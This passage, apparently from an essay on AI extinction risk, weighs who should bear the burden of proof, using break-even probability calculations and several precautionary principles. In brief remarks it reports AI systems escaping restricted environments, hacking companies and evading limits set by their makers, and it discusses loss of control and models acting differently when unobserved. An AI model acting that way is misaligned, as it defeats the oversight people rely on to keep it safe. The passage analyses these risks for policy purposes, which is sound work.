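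Even if "immediate" refers to the harm itself, people who know the field disagree about whether AI qualifies. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that the chance of AI killing everyone was more than 10 percent. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that he meant by 2030, whereas Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he meant within ten years. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, responded that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which is very close to Thierer's own wording (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI will do soon but found his account disconcerting and plausible,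 according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

Permanent loss of control may fail another of Thierer's conditions for precaution. It is irreversible, but if people stayed healthy and well fed under AI rule, someone could argue that the harm was "intangible", which counts against precaution in his table. To stop a gradual handover, an objector would have to persuade officials that thousands of small steps, such as a bank letting an AI system decide on loans, amount to one harm. Wang wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", but under Thierer's test it is hard to say which step anyone could forbid.

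Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science-fiction author, has set a different condition. He wants many people and companies to have access to powerful AI, which he likens to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons, and he regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. In *Plural AI*, an interview published in November, Naam (2026) said that to change this preference he would have to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

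A "material" risk can be far from "highly probable", so in this respect Naam sets a lower bar for objectors than Thierer does in his table. But the phrase "by itself" excludes many dangers. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that very capable AI would give to people, and he imagines a doomsday cult asking such a system to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. That system would not be acting by itself. In a gradual handover, where many institutions pass work to many systems, no single model would be acting by itself either. Naam's condition also depends on what he would believe, and two people can see the same evidence and believe different things.

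### The break-even probability

Benefit-cost analysis, which Thierer asks for, can say how probable a harm has to be before we should hold back. Let B be the benefit if the technology turns out to be safe, L the loss if it does the harm, and p the probability of the harm. If we go ahead, the expected benefit is (1 − p)B and the expected loss is pL. Going ahead is better on average than doing nothing if

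(1 − p)B > pL

Multiplying out the left side gives B − pB > pL, so B > p(B + L). The highest acceptable probability is therefore

p* = B / (B + L)

Suppose a fitness wristband's strap may cause a rash. Buyers gain $40 million if the strap is fine, and refunds and doctor visits cost $10 million if it isn't. Selling the wristband is worth the risk as long as the probability of harm is below 40 / (40 + 10), or 80 percent. The company can reasonably sell it even if it will probably cause rashes, and can change the strap when people complain. With numbers like these, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the sale.

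Suppose the harm is the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people. American agencies weighing safety rules value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. They base such figures on what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, L is 8 billion times $10 million, or $80 quadrillion. If B is $1 quadrillion, roughly eight or nine years of the world's current economic output, then p* is 1 / (1 + 80), or about 1.2 percent.

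On these numbers, an objector who shows a 2 percent chance of extinction has done enough. But most people would call a 2 percent chance improbable, and in Thierer's table an improbable harm is a poor reason for precaution. His use of benefit-cost analysis therefore conflicts with his condition that a harm be "highly probable". In a benefit-cost analysis, as on Feinberg's sliding scale, the probability needed to justify holding back falls as the possible loss grows. Under Thierer's condition, it stays high however large the loss. He could avoid the conflict by dropping the condition.

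The 1.2 percent limit is based only on people alive now. Including one later generation of the same size doubles L and lowers the limit to about 0.6 percent. Including 99 such generations lowers it to about 0.01 percent.

Counting the lives that AI might save raises the limit. About 60 million people die each year. If AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, the benefit would be $60 trillion a year at $10 million per life, or more than $1 quadrillion over 17 years. Still, some of the risks that people in the industry talk about would require much larger benefits to justify. A 10 percent chance of extinction would break even only if the benefits were worth about $8.9 quadrillion, or around 75 years of current world output.

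The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain loss of the same average size. At the limit, a 1.2 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain deaths of about 99 million people. Many of us would think extinction worse than that comparison implies, because nobody would be left to recover. The $10 million figure is also a doubtful guide here, because it comes from people's choices about slightly safer cars and jobs. Someone who would accept $1,000 to take a tiny extra risk might refuse any sum to let her whole family die.

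Finally, B and p have to belong to the same decision. If a regulator allows fifty AI models in a row, each with an independent 1.2 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 45 percent. A developer therefore has to justify each new model by the benefits that model adds, not by the benefits of AI as a whole.

### When the burden decides the result

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.2 percent. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) put it at 0.38 percent.

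Others are much further apart. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the danger, predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator and former investment banker (not the Narayanan who co-wrote the essay on unreliable probabilities), called the probability "literally zero" in an interview with Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He argues that competition, and the need for somebody to pay for every data center, will keep any one AI from taking over.

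For each estimate, the table shows who could win if everyone accepted it. The objector has to show that extinction is more likely than not, and the developer has to show that the risk is below 1.2 percent.

| Estimate | Chance of extinction | Objector succeeds? | Developer succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash Narayanan | Zero by 2050 | No | Yes |
| Median superforecaster | 0.38 percent by 2100 | No | Yes |
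| Median AI expert | 3 percent by 2100 | No | No |
| Hinton | 10 to 20 percent | No | No |
| Bensinger and colleagues | The expected result, with current methods | Yes | No |

At 3 percent, or even 20 percent, neither side can meet its standard, so the AI system goes ahead only if the objector has the burden of proof. A legislature that doesn't know which estimate to believe is in a similar position, because neither side can show that the other estimates are wrong. The burden hardly matters in the wristband case, because even if some experts put the chance of a rash at 1 percent and others at 50 percent, every estimate is below the 80 percent limit.

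An estimate is also only useful if people agree on what is being estimated. Prakash Narayanan gives a 5 percent chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body in favor of silicon, but he doesn't count this as doom. He may be right if a person survives the move to a machine. But if the person dies and the machine merely resembles her, then his estimate is a 5 percent chance of replacement, which is well above the limit.

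### Why testing cannot settle it

Manufacturers usually deal with this kind of uncertainty by testing. Suppose a phone battery has a chance r of catching fire each time someone charges it, independently of other charges. The chance of n charges without a fire is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. This falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so if we see no fires in n charges, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that fewer than 1 charge in 10,000 starts a fire, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 charges without one, which takes a month with a thousand phones charged once a day.

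Some people want AI to be equally safe. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira interviews Craig Kaplan, who puts the risk of doom at 10 percent and hopes to bring it below 1 in 10,000 with a network of AI systems that check each other's work. To confirm that number by testing, he would need about 30,000 separate worlds with such a network, and humanity would have to survive in every one. We have only one world, so he can't run that test.

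A laboratory can count smaller failures. It might run a model 30,000 times in a simulated office and find that the model never tries to get around its restrictions. This would be good evidence about that model in that simulation, but weaker evidence about the next model, a real office, or what the model does when it can tell that nobody is testing it. A low rate of small failures also doesn't show how often one of them would grow into permanent loss of control.

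Advocates sometimes appeal to humanity's record of survival. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, told Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that history is full of stories about how "it could have gone poorly and it never did". But people can only look back on their history if their ancestors survived, so they would find this record whether the dangers had been small or large. Most earlier inventions were also very different from a system that might pursue plans of its own. Korman's better argument is that bad events short of extinction will give people a chance to step in, but that helps only if they can correct the harm in time.

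Objectors have no track record to cite either. AI systems have broken out of the restricted environments meant to contain them and hacked into companies, but nobody has seen one take control of a country, let alone of humanity. Objectors can argue from these incidents that worse is possible, but they can't calculate how often such incidents lead to catastrophe.

### Are the estimates good enough to use?

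Without a track record, people estimate the risk of extinction by AI using judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They point out that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no similar cases exist for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

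A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists use records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has anything similar for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do.

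That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments in the tournament differed widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave numbers too close to zero to see on a graph. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid participants for persuading others. One person's numbers can also vary. Hinton once said that 10 percent over twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and on another occasion that he thought the risk was over 50 percent.

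We also can't find out whom to trust by checking forecasters' records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Under a common scoring method, we would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could therefore have an excellent record.

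Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters exaggerate this probability, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers. They also warn against multiplying a made-up probability by an almost unlimited loss, such as the lives of everyone who might ever exist, because almost any restriction would then seem worthwhile. This is a good objection to pushing the break-even limit toward zero by counting more and more future generations, but it is weaker against the 1.2 percent limit, which counts only people alive today.

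A Talking Points Memo article similarly objects to "putting probabilities on things" that people have no framework for estimating. The philosopher Carissa Véliz also told The Irish Times that the superforecasters are probably closest to the truth, but that forecasts are "all over the place because we are clueless".

But if we are clueless, we don't know that the risk is low. A developer that goes ahead is acting as though p were below p*, with no better evidence than the objector has for the opposite. Confident dismissals can also be badly wrong. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

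Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion also depends on a view about who bears the burden of evidence. In a footnote, they call this burden "asymmetric" because the people who cite high estimates want governments to restrict others' freedom. They think a state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason for a government to need more than a forecaster's hunch before it bans something. But the belief that the risk is acceptably small is controversial too, and a developer who acts on it exposes people who reasonably reject it. Unreliable estimates are a reason to go ahead only if we have already decided that objectors bear the burden.

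Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. They can consistently say this about a risk that nobody can estimate, just as we can know that removing a handrail makes a staircase more dangerous without knowing how many people will fall. But an objector can argue in the same way that releasing a more capable system that its makers don't fully understand increases the danger. Governments also need to know how their policies would do if the risk were high, because a rule that does some good when the risk is negligible may be far too weak when it is 10 percent.

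### Making developers prove safety

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, would reverse Thierer's default and make developers prove that their systems are safe. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues against relying on their word, pointing out that tobacco companies told the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He also argues that AI researchers and executives cannot judge the dangers of AI development impartially when their careers and stock options depend on its being unobstructed.

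This is a good reason to want evidence from outsiders, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. Nielsen doubts that self-interest explains much of the disagreement. He observes that many people who worry about extinction have given up large fortunes to work on safety, and that the skeptics want to stay alive as much as anyone.

Yampolskiy's rule, like Thierer's demand for clear evidence of actual harm, requires proof that nobody can supply. Yampolskiy writes that superintelligent systems "don't currently exist and therefore are not subject to empirical testing for safety". He adds that complex software may be impossible to make safe enough, even in principle. If proof means a track record, no developer could provide it, and the rule would amount to a ban. Yampolskiy might accept a ban, since he considers ignoring a possible existential risk the greatest mistake anyone can make.

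Someone who thinks people should eventually build such systems would have to accept less than proof of safety from developers. A regulator could set a maximum probability of catastrophe in advance and require a developer to give a structured, evidence-based argument that its system stays below that limit. Independent experts would then look for flaws in the argument. They would need access to the system and the company's records, because a developer that wants to release a product has little reason to look hard for evidence against it.

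## Precautionary rules that put the burden on the innovator

Yampolskiy's demand that developers prove their systems safe is a very strict version of the precautionary principle. The mildest versions only stop officials from using a lack of proof of harm as an excuse to do nothing. Critics usually attack the strict versions, and supporters often respond by defending the mild ones, so we need to know what each version requires before we test any of them on AI.

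### Three versions and their working parts

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Daniel Steel divides each version of the precautionary principle into a threat, a state of knowledge about it, and a recommended precaution. For example, a label on allergy pills might have a warning not to drive until you know how the pills affect you, because you could fall asleep at the wheel. Some versions of the principle also assign the burden of proof.

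Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the version of the precautionary principle that lawyers cite most. When an activity could do serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a government may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. If a river town is deciding whether to make a paint factory install a filter, the mayor can't refuse merely because nobody has proved that the paint kills fish. She can refuse because the damage would be slight, or because a cheaper measure would work as well. The rule lowers the standard of proof for people who want to protect the river, but it doesn't require the factory to prove anything.

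The Wingspread Statement puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on it at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. They called for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, and did not require the harm to be serious. They also wanted the people who might be affected to take part in the decision. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, explained in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness".

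The statement does not specify how strong the developer's proof must be. The usual idea is that the developer must meet some threshold of evidence, as an objector otherwise would. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a common misconception that the developer must prove safety with absolute certainty. Nobody could do that, but a paint factory could, for example, provide two years of clean river tests.

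A rule that treats a product as safe until someone shows otherwise also gives its maker a reason not to look for problems. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri therefore suggested sharing the burden of proof. Those who want a restriction would present some evidence of serious harm, and the maker would have to supply information about the product to get approval.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had already proposed a more drastic rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He held that nobody may ever stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He accepted that people gamble all the time and that most gambles affect others. But he thought humanity has no right to commit suicide, whether or not an individual does, and that nobody can agree to it on behalf of people not yet born. In his view, a leader might risk the nation's survival to save it from a terrible fate,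 but not to improve a life that is already tolerable.

For dangers of this size, Jonas gave more weight to gloomy forecasts than to hopeful ones, which he called a "heuristic of fear". Critics object that favoring the evidence on one side leads to false beliefs. But people can act on a fear without believing it, as when they leave a building because the fire alarm is ringing, even though they think someone has probably burned the toast.

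| Version | What harm triggers it | How much evidence | Response | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't postpone cost-effective measures | Not moved |
| Wingspread | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects may be unproven | Take precautions, after considering the alternatives | On whoever wants to act, to an unstated standard |
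| Jonas | The end of humanity or of what makes it human | A serious possibility | Don't take the gamble | In effect, on whoever wants to gamble |

Jonas's rule covers replacement most directly. It forbids risking extinction, and because it also protects humanity's essence, it probably covers people who survive but can never again govern themselves. It would exclude the usual case for accepting the risk, because new medicines and greater wealth would only improve a life that many people already find tolerable. But if someone wanted to build AI to save humanity from another disaster, the rule seems to count against both building it and holding back.

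### The paralysis objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Suppose a city is considering a new mosquito spray. The spray might harm children, but without it the mosquitoes might spread dengue fever. A rule that requires precautions against any threat of harm forbids both spraying and not spraying. Sunstein thought people miss this because they concentrate on one danger, often the new or vivid one, and overlook the others.

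AI raises the same difficulty. A superintelligent system, one far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might kill everyone. But if nobody builds one, a pandemic that it could have stopped might kill a great many people, and if careful countries hold back, a careless country might build it first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Martin Peterson once proposed ruling out any option with a nonzero chance of an outcome below a fixed floor. If human extinction falls below that floor, the rule would exclude building superintelligence, but it would probably exclude not building it as well, leaving no options.

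Steel defends precaution, but in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* he finds its defenders' common replies inadequate. One reply is to ignore any threat below a set level of evidence. This helps if the evidence about the spray is flimsy and the evidence about dengue is good, but if both pass the threshold, the city faces the same problem. Another is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the danger from the new activity should count for more. Steel points out that regulating is also an action, so officials who ban the spray can't claim that they merely failed to prevent the dengue cases that result.

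Critics call the mild versions too obvious to matter, because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions. But Thierer comes close to insisting on something just as unobtainable when he demands clear evidence of actual harm. The Rio rule, if extended from the environment to AI, would stop a government from using that demand as its reason to wait.

### Limiting precaution to catastrophes

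Sunstein still supported precaution against some potential disasters. In *Laws of Fear* he accepted an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for those whose probability nobody can estimate, and in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he developed it into a catastrophic harm precautionary principle.

Under the mildest form of Sunstein's precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, regulators would count even very unlikely catastrophes at their full expected harm, because people tend to neglect such risks. A stronger form would let regulators pay extra for a margin of safety, as homeowners do. If a $300,000 house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, the average loss is $300 a year, but many owners would pay $500 for insurance. When regulators can't assign probabilities at all, they may sometimes choose whatever rules out the worst outcome. Sunstein also wants them to consider what the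 precaution costs, who pays for it, and whether it creates new dangers.

If regulators applied his principle to AI and gave the loss of humanity twice its ordinary weight, the break-even probability in the earlier example would fall from about 1.2 percent to about 0.6 percent. But they would have to give the same extra weight to any catastrophe that AI might prevent, so the principle alone doesn't determine whether to restrict AI.

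In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to define when people may ignore probabilities and consider only the worst case. He started from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

Maximin is often foolish. In an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin chooses the first because its worst outcome is better, 6 rather than 5. Even if we were 99 percent sure of getting 15 from the second option, maximin would have us give up that large gain to avoid a tiny loss.

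Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls had imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor in it, and argued that they should secure themselves against the worst position. Gardiner would apply maximin only if

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
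- people care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to unacceptable results; and
- the outcomes in question are realistic.

Insurance again illustrates the idea. A family may buy it without knowing how likely a fire is, because it won't much miss the premium and could not bear to lose its home.

### Superintelligent AI under Gardiner's conditions

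The condition about probabilities is the easiest to satisfy. Narayanan and Kapoor treated the unreliability of extinction estimates as a reason not to restrict AI development, but under Gardiner's rule that unreliability helps justify caution. People who are sure whether AI will cause extinction, such as Prakash Narayanan on one side and Bensinger and colleagues on the other, would deny that the condition holds.

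The condition people dispute most is that the gains matter little. The cautious option would leave the world with today's medicine and today's AI. A healthy person with a good income might be content with that, but someone dying of an incurable disease or living in extreme poverty might not regard it as an acceptable minimum at all. The economist Jonathan Aldred read the condition differently, as holding when some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Many people think of extinction this way, but some would accept a small risk of it for a cure. The condition is also easier to satisfy if the cautious option is a delay rather than a permanent ban, because most of the gains would still arrive, though too late for some patients.

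Nearly everyone except some advocates of succession agrees that extinction is unacceptable. But Gardiner's rule also requires the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and that condition is hard to meet. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects within a century, putting engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 and unaligned AI at about 1 in 10. These are his personal judgments, but they are enough to show that humanity could also end without superintelligence. If extinction is the worst case of both options, maximin treats them as tied. To break the tie, we would have to ask which option makes extinction more likely, but Gardiner's rule was supposed to work without probabilities.

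The requirement that outcomes be realistic exists to exclude fantasies. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that we shouldn't take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful". Some opponents of AI regulation put extinction in this category. During the debate over a California AI bill, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained about "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

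But a danger can be plausible without being probable. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by asking, for instance, whether the danger fits with what scientists already know and whether anything similar has happened. Loss of control does fairly well on this test. Avoiding being switched off can help a system achieve its goal, and AI systems have already evaded limits their makers set. There is less agreement about whether anyone can build a system capable enough to turn this into a catastrophe.

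Even if all four conditions held, somebody would have to make the choice. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) raises this as a main objection to applying Rawls's reasoning to climate policy. Rawls could stipulate one chooser and two well-defined options because he was describing a thought experiment, but real governments face many different decisions. A government that adopts strict climate rules may see its factories move abroad, or lose an election to a party that abandons the rules.

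Similarly, a single legislature can ban the development of superintelligence only within its own country, and its AI companies might then move elsewhere. Not building is a clearer option for AI than its counterpart in climate policy, though. Stopping emissions requires people to invent and build a new energy system without knowing exactly how it will work, while avoiding superintelligence only requires them not to build it. But nobody has tested how well governments could enforce this worldwide.

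### What if the gains are what we regret?

Maximin also ignores the benefits we lose by being cautious. The minimax regret rule counts them. An option's regret in a given state of the world is how much worse it would turn out than the best option in that state. Under the rule, we pick the option whose largest regret is smallest.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave the example of a dying lake, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Adding iron acetate may or may not save the lake, but it will harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. If we add iron and the lake dies anyway, we lose 17. If we do nothing, we lose at most 12, so under maximin we should do nothing. But if the iron would have saved the lake, doing nothing means losing 12 instead of 5, a regret of 7. The largest regret from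 adding iron is only 5, so under minimax regret, which is also a cautious rule, we should add it.

These rules are more likely to agree about superintelligence. Our regret would be the loss of humanity if we build it and it kills everyone, and the lost benefits if we don't build it and it would have been safe. As long as we think losing everyone is worse than missing the benefits, minimax regret also favors not building. An enthusiast can reverse this by claiming that the benefits are larger than the loss, for example because AI would let trillions of future people exist who otherwise would not. But if those people count, the loss from extinction also includes the trillions who would then never exist.

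### Making the precaution pass its own test

Steel finds Gardiner's core principle coherent but close to trivial, because almost any sensible rule recommends a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe. The core gives little guidance in the hard cases, where the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, denying that a single principle lies behind our intuitions and comparing precaution to the varied practices of navigation. A captain in fog, for example, slows down, posts a lookout and stays well clear of the rocks, and it makes little sense to ask which of these is the strongest form of caution.

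Steel still thinks one principle can cover these cases. His answer to paralysis is proportionality, which he defines as consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. Regulators start with the harm they want to prevent, then use the weakest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the precaution may be a ban, a postponement or simply more research.

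A precautionary rule needs a standard of evidence, because a rule against anything that could conceivably end humanity would forbid both superintelligence and a ban on it. The ban could conceivably prevent the one invention that would have stopped a deadly plague. Regulators would therefore have to ask for more evidence, perhaps a mechanism that many experts find credible and some observed behavior that fits it. Loss of control arguably meets this standard. The plague scenario meets it only if the plague comes during the ban, ordinary medicine fails and superintelligence would have succeeded. If regulators agreed, they could restrict superintelligence without forbidding their own restriction.

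Steel's method doesn't need a calculation, but a rough one makes the comparison clearer. If Ord is right about engineered pandemics and the danger is spread evenly over the century, a five-year delay exposes humanity to a risk of about 1 in 600, or 0.17 percent. Even on the generous assumption that superintelligence would remove this risk at once, the delay makes humanity safer if it cuts the danger from AI by more than 0.17 percentage points.

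If that danger is 3 percent, the median AI expert's estimate, the delay has to remove only about one-eighteenth of it. If it is 0.38 percent, the median superforecaster's estimate, the delay has to remove almost half. Five years of research might well remove one-eighteenth of the danger, but a reduction of almost half is much harder to believe. This comparison covers only the survival of humanity and leaves out the people earlier medicines would have saved.

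### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and four co-authors proposed a rule that applies only when harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. In those cases, nobody may go ahead without near-certainty that the action is safe, and whoever proposes it must provide the proof.

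Their argument is about taking a small risk again and again. If 100 people each play Russian roulette once with a six-chamber revolver, about 83 of them survive. If one person plays 100 times, the chance of surviving is (5/6)^100, or about 1 in 80 million. The average over many players is not a useful estimate of the odds for one who keeps playing. Much smaller risks also add up. A civilization that accepts a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000.

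This gives Taleb and his co-authors an answer to the charge that precaution leads to paralysis. Crossing a road is dangerous, but one person's accident doesn't spread to everyone else, so their principle doesn't apply to it. They applied it to genetically modified crops, but many scientists rejected this because they saw no credible way for such crops to cause global ruin. The principle fits AI better, since people can copy a system and run it worldwide within hours.

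The argument depends on each new system carrying roughly the same risk. If the first superintelligent system carried a 1 percent risk, the second half as much, and so on, the total risk would never exceed 2 percent, however many systems people built. A developer could argue that the risk from AI would fall like this, because the dangerous period would end once people understood the technology. But developers would have to show this, and competition could make later systems more dangerous.

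The same arithmetic applies to waiting. If engineered pandemics threaten humanity every year, doing nothing about them also leads to ruin. So although this principle doesn't cause paralysis over road crossings and mosquito sprays, it can when both building AI and refusing to build it carry a risk of extinction. Demanding near-certainty from the developer alone would then amount to assuming that waiting is safe.

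### More's proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the modern transhumanist movement, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to precaution. He wanted people to protect the freedom to innovate while examining dangers seriously. Under his principle, decision makers should rely on science rather than popular fears, count the benefits lost through a restriction, and treat natural risks on the same terms as technological ones. Any restriction should be in proportion to the likely harm.

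Much of this is a middle position. A city that followed it would compare the dangers of the mosquito spray with those of dengue, as Sunstein recommends. But More, like Thierer, put the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions. He also asked that the harm be severe and have a significant probability, and he gave known threats priority over hypothetical ones.

More's principle gives mixed results for AI. A 3 percent chance of extinction may not count as significant, and a regulator might always find known threats to deal with first. But More gave less weight to harms that people could adapt to, and people can't adapt to extinction. On that basis, someone could defend strict limits on superintelligence within his framework, provided they first persuaded others that the probability was high enough.

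### A duty to regulate under international law?

Most legal scholars who invoke precaution treat it as a rule for governments. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have an international duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They observe that existing AI rules mainly cover issues like privacy and consumer safety.

They first argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, for example, countries may adopt provisional food-safety measures when the science is insufficient. They then argue that the principle can require action as well as allow it. In 2011, the seabed chamber of an international tribunal held that states sponsoring mining companies must take care to prevent damage where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Finally, they connect precaution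 to the right to life. This matters in practice because human rights courts can already hear complaints, while it is unclear which other court would decide a case about AI and extinction.

Each step is open to challenge. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law the precautionary principle applies only to the environment. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general principle. Seabed mining rules may not apply to AI laboratories. And if a duty arose whenever the risk of extinction was above zero, it would cover so many activities that paralysis would return. Druzin and colleagues partly answer the last point with Sunstein's exception for catastrophes, but a state would still need a standard of plausibility to know when the duty begins.

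Their weaker claim, that precaution entitles states to regulate, has better support. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body held that a country setting health policy need not follow the majority scientific opinion and may rely in good faith on a respected minority view. By analogy, a country that restricted superintelligent AI could defend itself against a trade complaint even if most experts thought the danger small.

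International courts have been much less willing to move the burden of proof. When Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills on the river between them, it argued that Uruguay should have to show that the mills would do no serious harm. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that a precautionary approach might be relevant but did not reverse the burden. Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden lacks enough international support. They would still place it on AI developers, who have most of the information about the danger, and would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential effects.

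The word "fully" sets too high a standard, since nobody completely understands the effects of any new technology. Sales controls would also miss any danger that arises earlier, while a company is training a system or using it internally.

Legal critics of AI regulation object to the precautionary duty as well as the burden of proof. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that the benefits of AI are certain while experts disagree about whether an existential risk exists, so governments should wait until they know more. This would be good advice if governments could count on learning more in time. In 1991, when scientists were less sure about climate change than they are now, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, speaking for small island states, said they could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

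### Where the burden can rest without paralysis

The table shows who bears the burden under each version, and whether the version can still give advice when every option is dangerous.

| Version | Burden of proof | Paralysis objection |
|---|---|---|
| Rio | Stays with objectors, at a lower standard | Survives, because it only removes an excuse for delay |
| Wingspread | Moves to whoever wants to act | Fails if people read it as requiring precautions against every threat |
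| Jonas | Moves to whoever would gamble with humanity | Fails if holding back is also such a gamble |
| Sunstein | Stays with regulators, who need less evidence of catastrophe | Survives, because it counts the dangers of precaution |
| Gardiner | Not assigned; someone must show that the conditions hold | Survives where they hold, which people dispute for AI |
| Steel | Depends on the version that regulators construct | Survives, because each version must pass the consistency test |
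| Taleb and co-authors | Moves to the innovator, at near-certainty | Survives for local harms, but not if waiting also risks ruin |
| More | Stays with those who want a restriction | Survives, because it weighs the dangers of every option |

The precautionary rules that clearly survive Sunstein's objection either leave the burden of proof with those who want a restriction or don't say who bears it. But moving the burden to developers need not cause paralysis. Sunstein's objection applies to a rule that forbids every dangerous option, whereas a burden of proof determines what happens while the evidence is unclear and forbids nothing permanently. It always gives an answer, because one side has to lose. If the maker of the mosquito spray bears the burden and the tests are inconclusive, the city doesn't spray.

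That may be the wrong answer during a dengue epidemic, when keeping things as they are is itself deadly. A sensible rule would then let the maker meet the burden of proof by showing that the disease is the greater danger. Developers of superintelligent AI could likewise bear the burden at the start, to a standard short of certainty, and meet it by showing either that their system is safe enough or that humanity would be in greater danger without it.

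## Correcting harm after it happens

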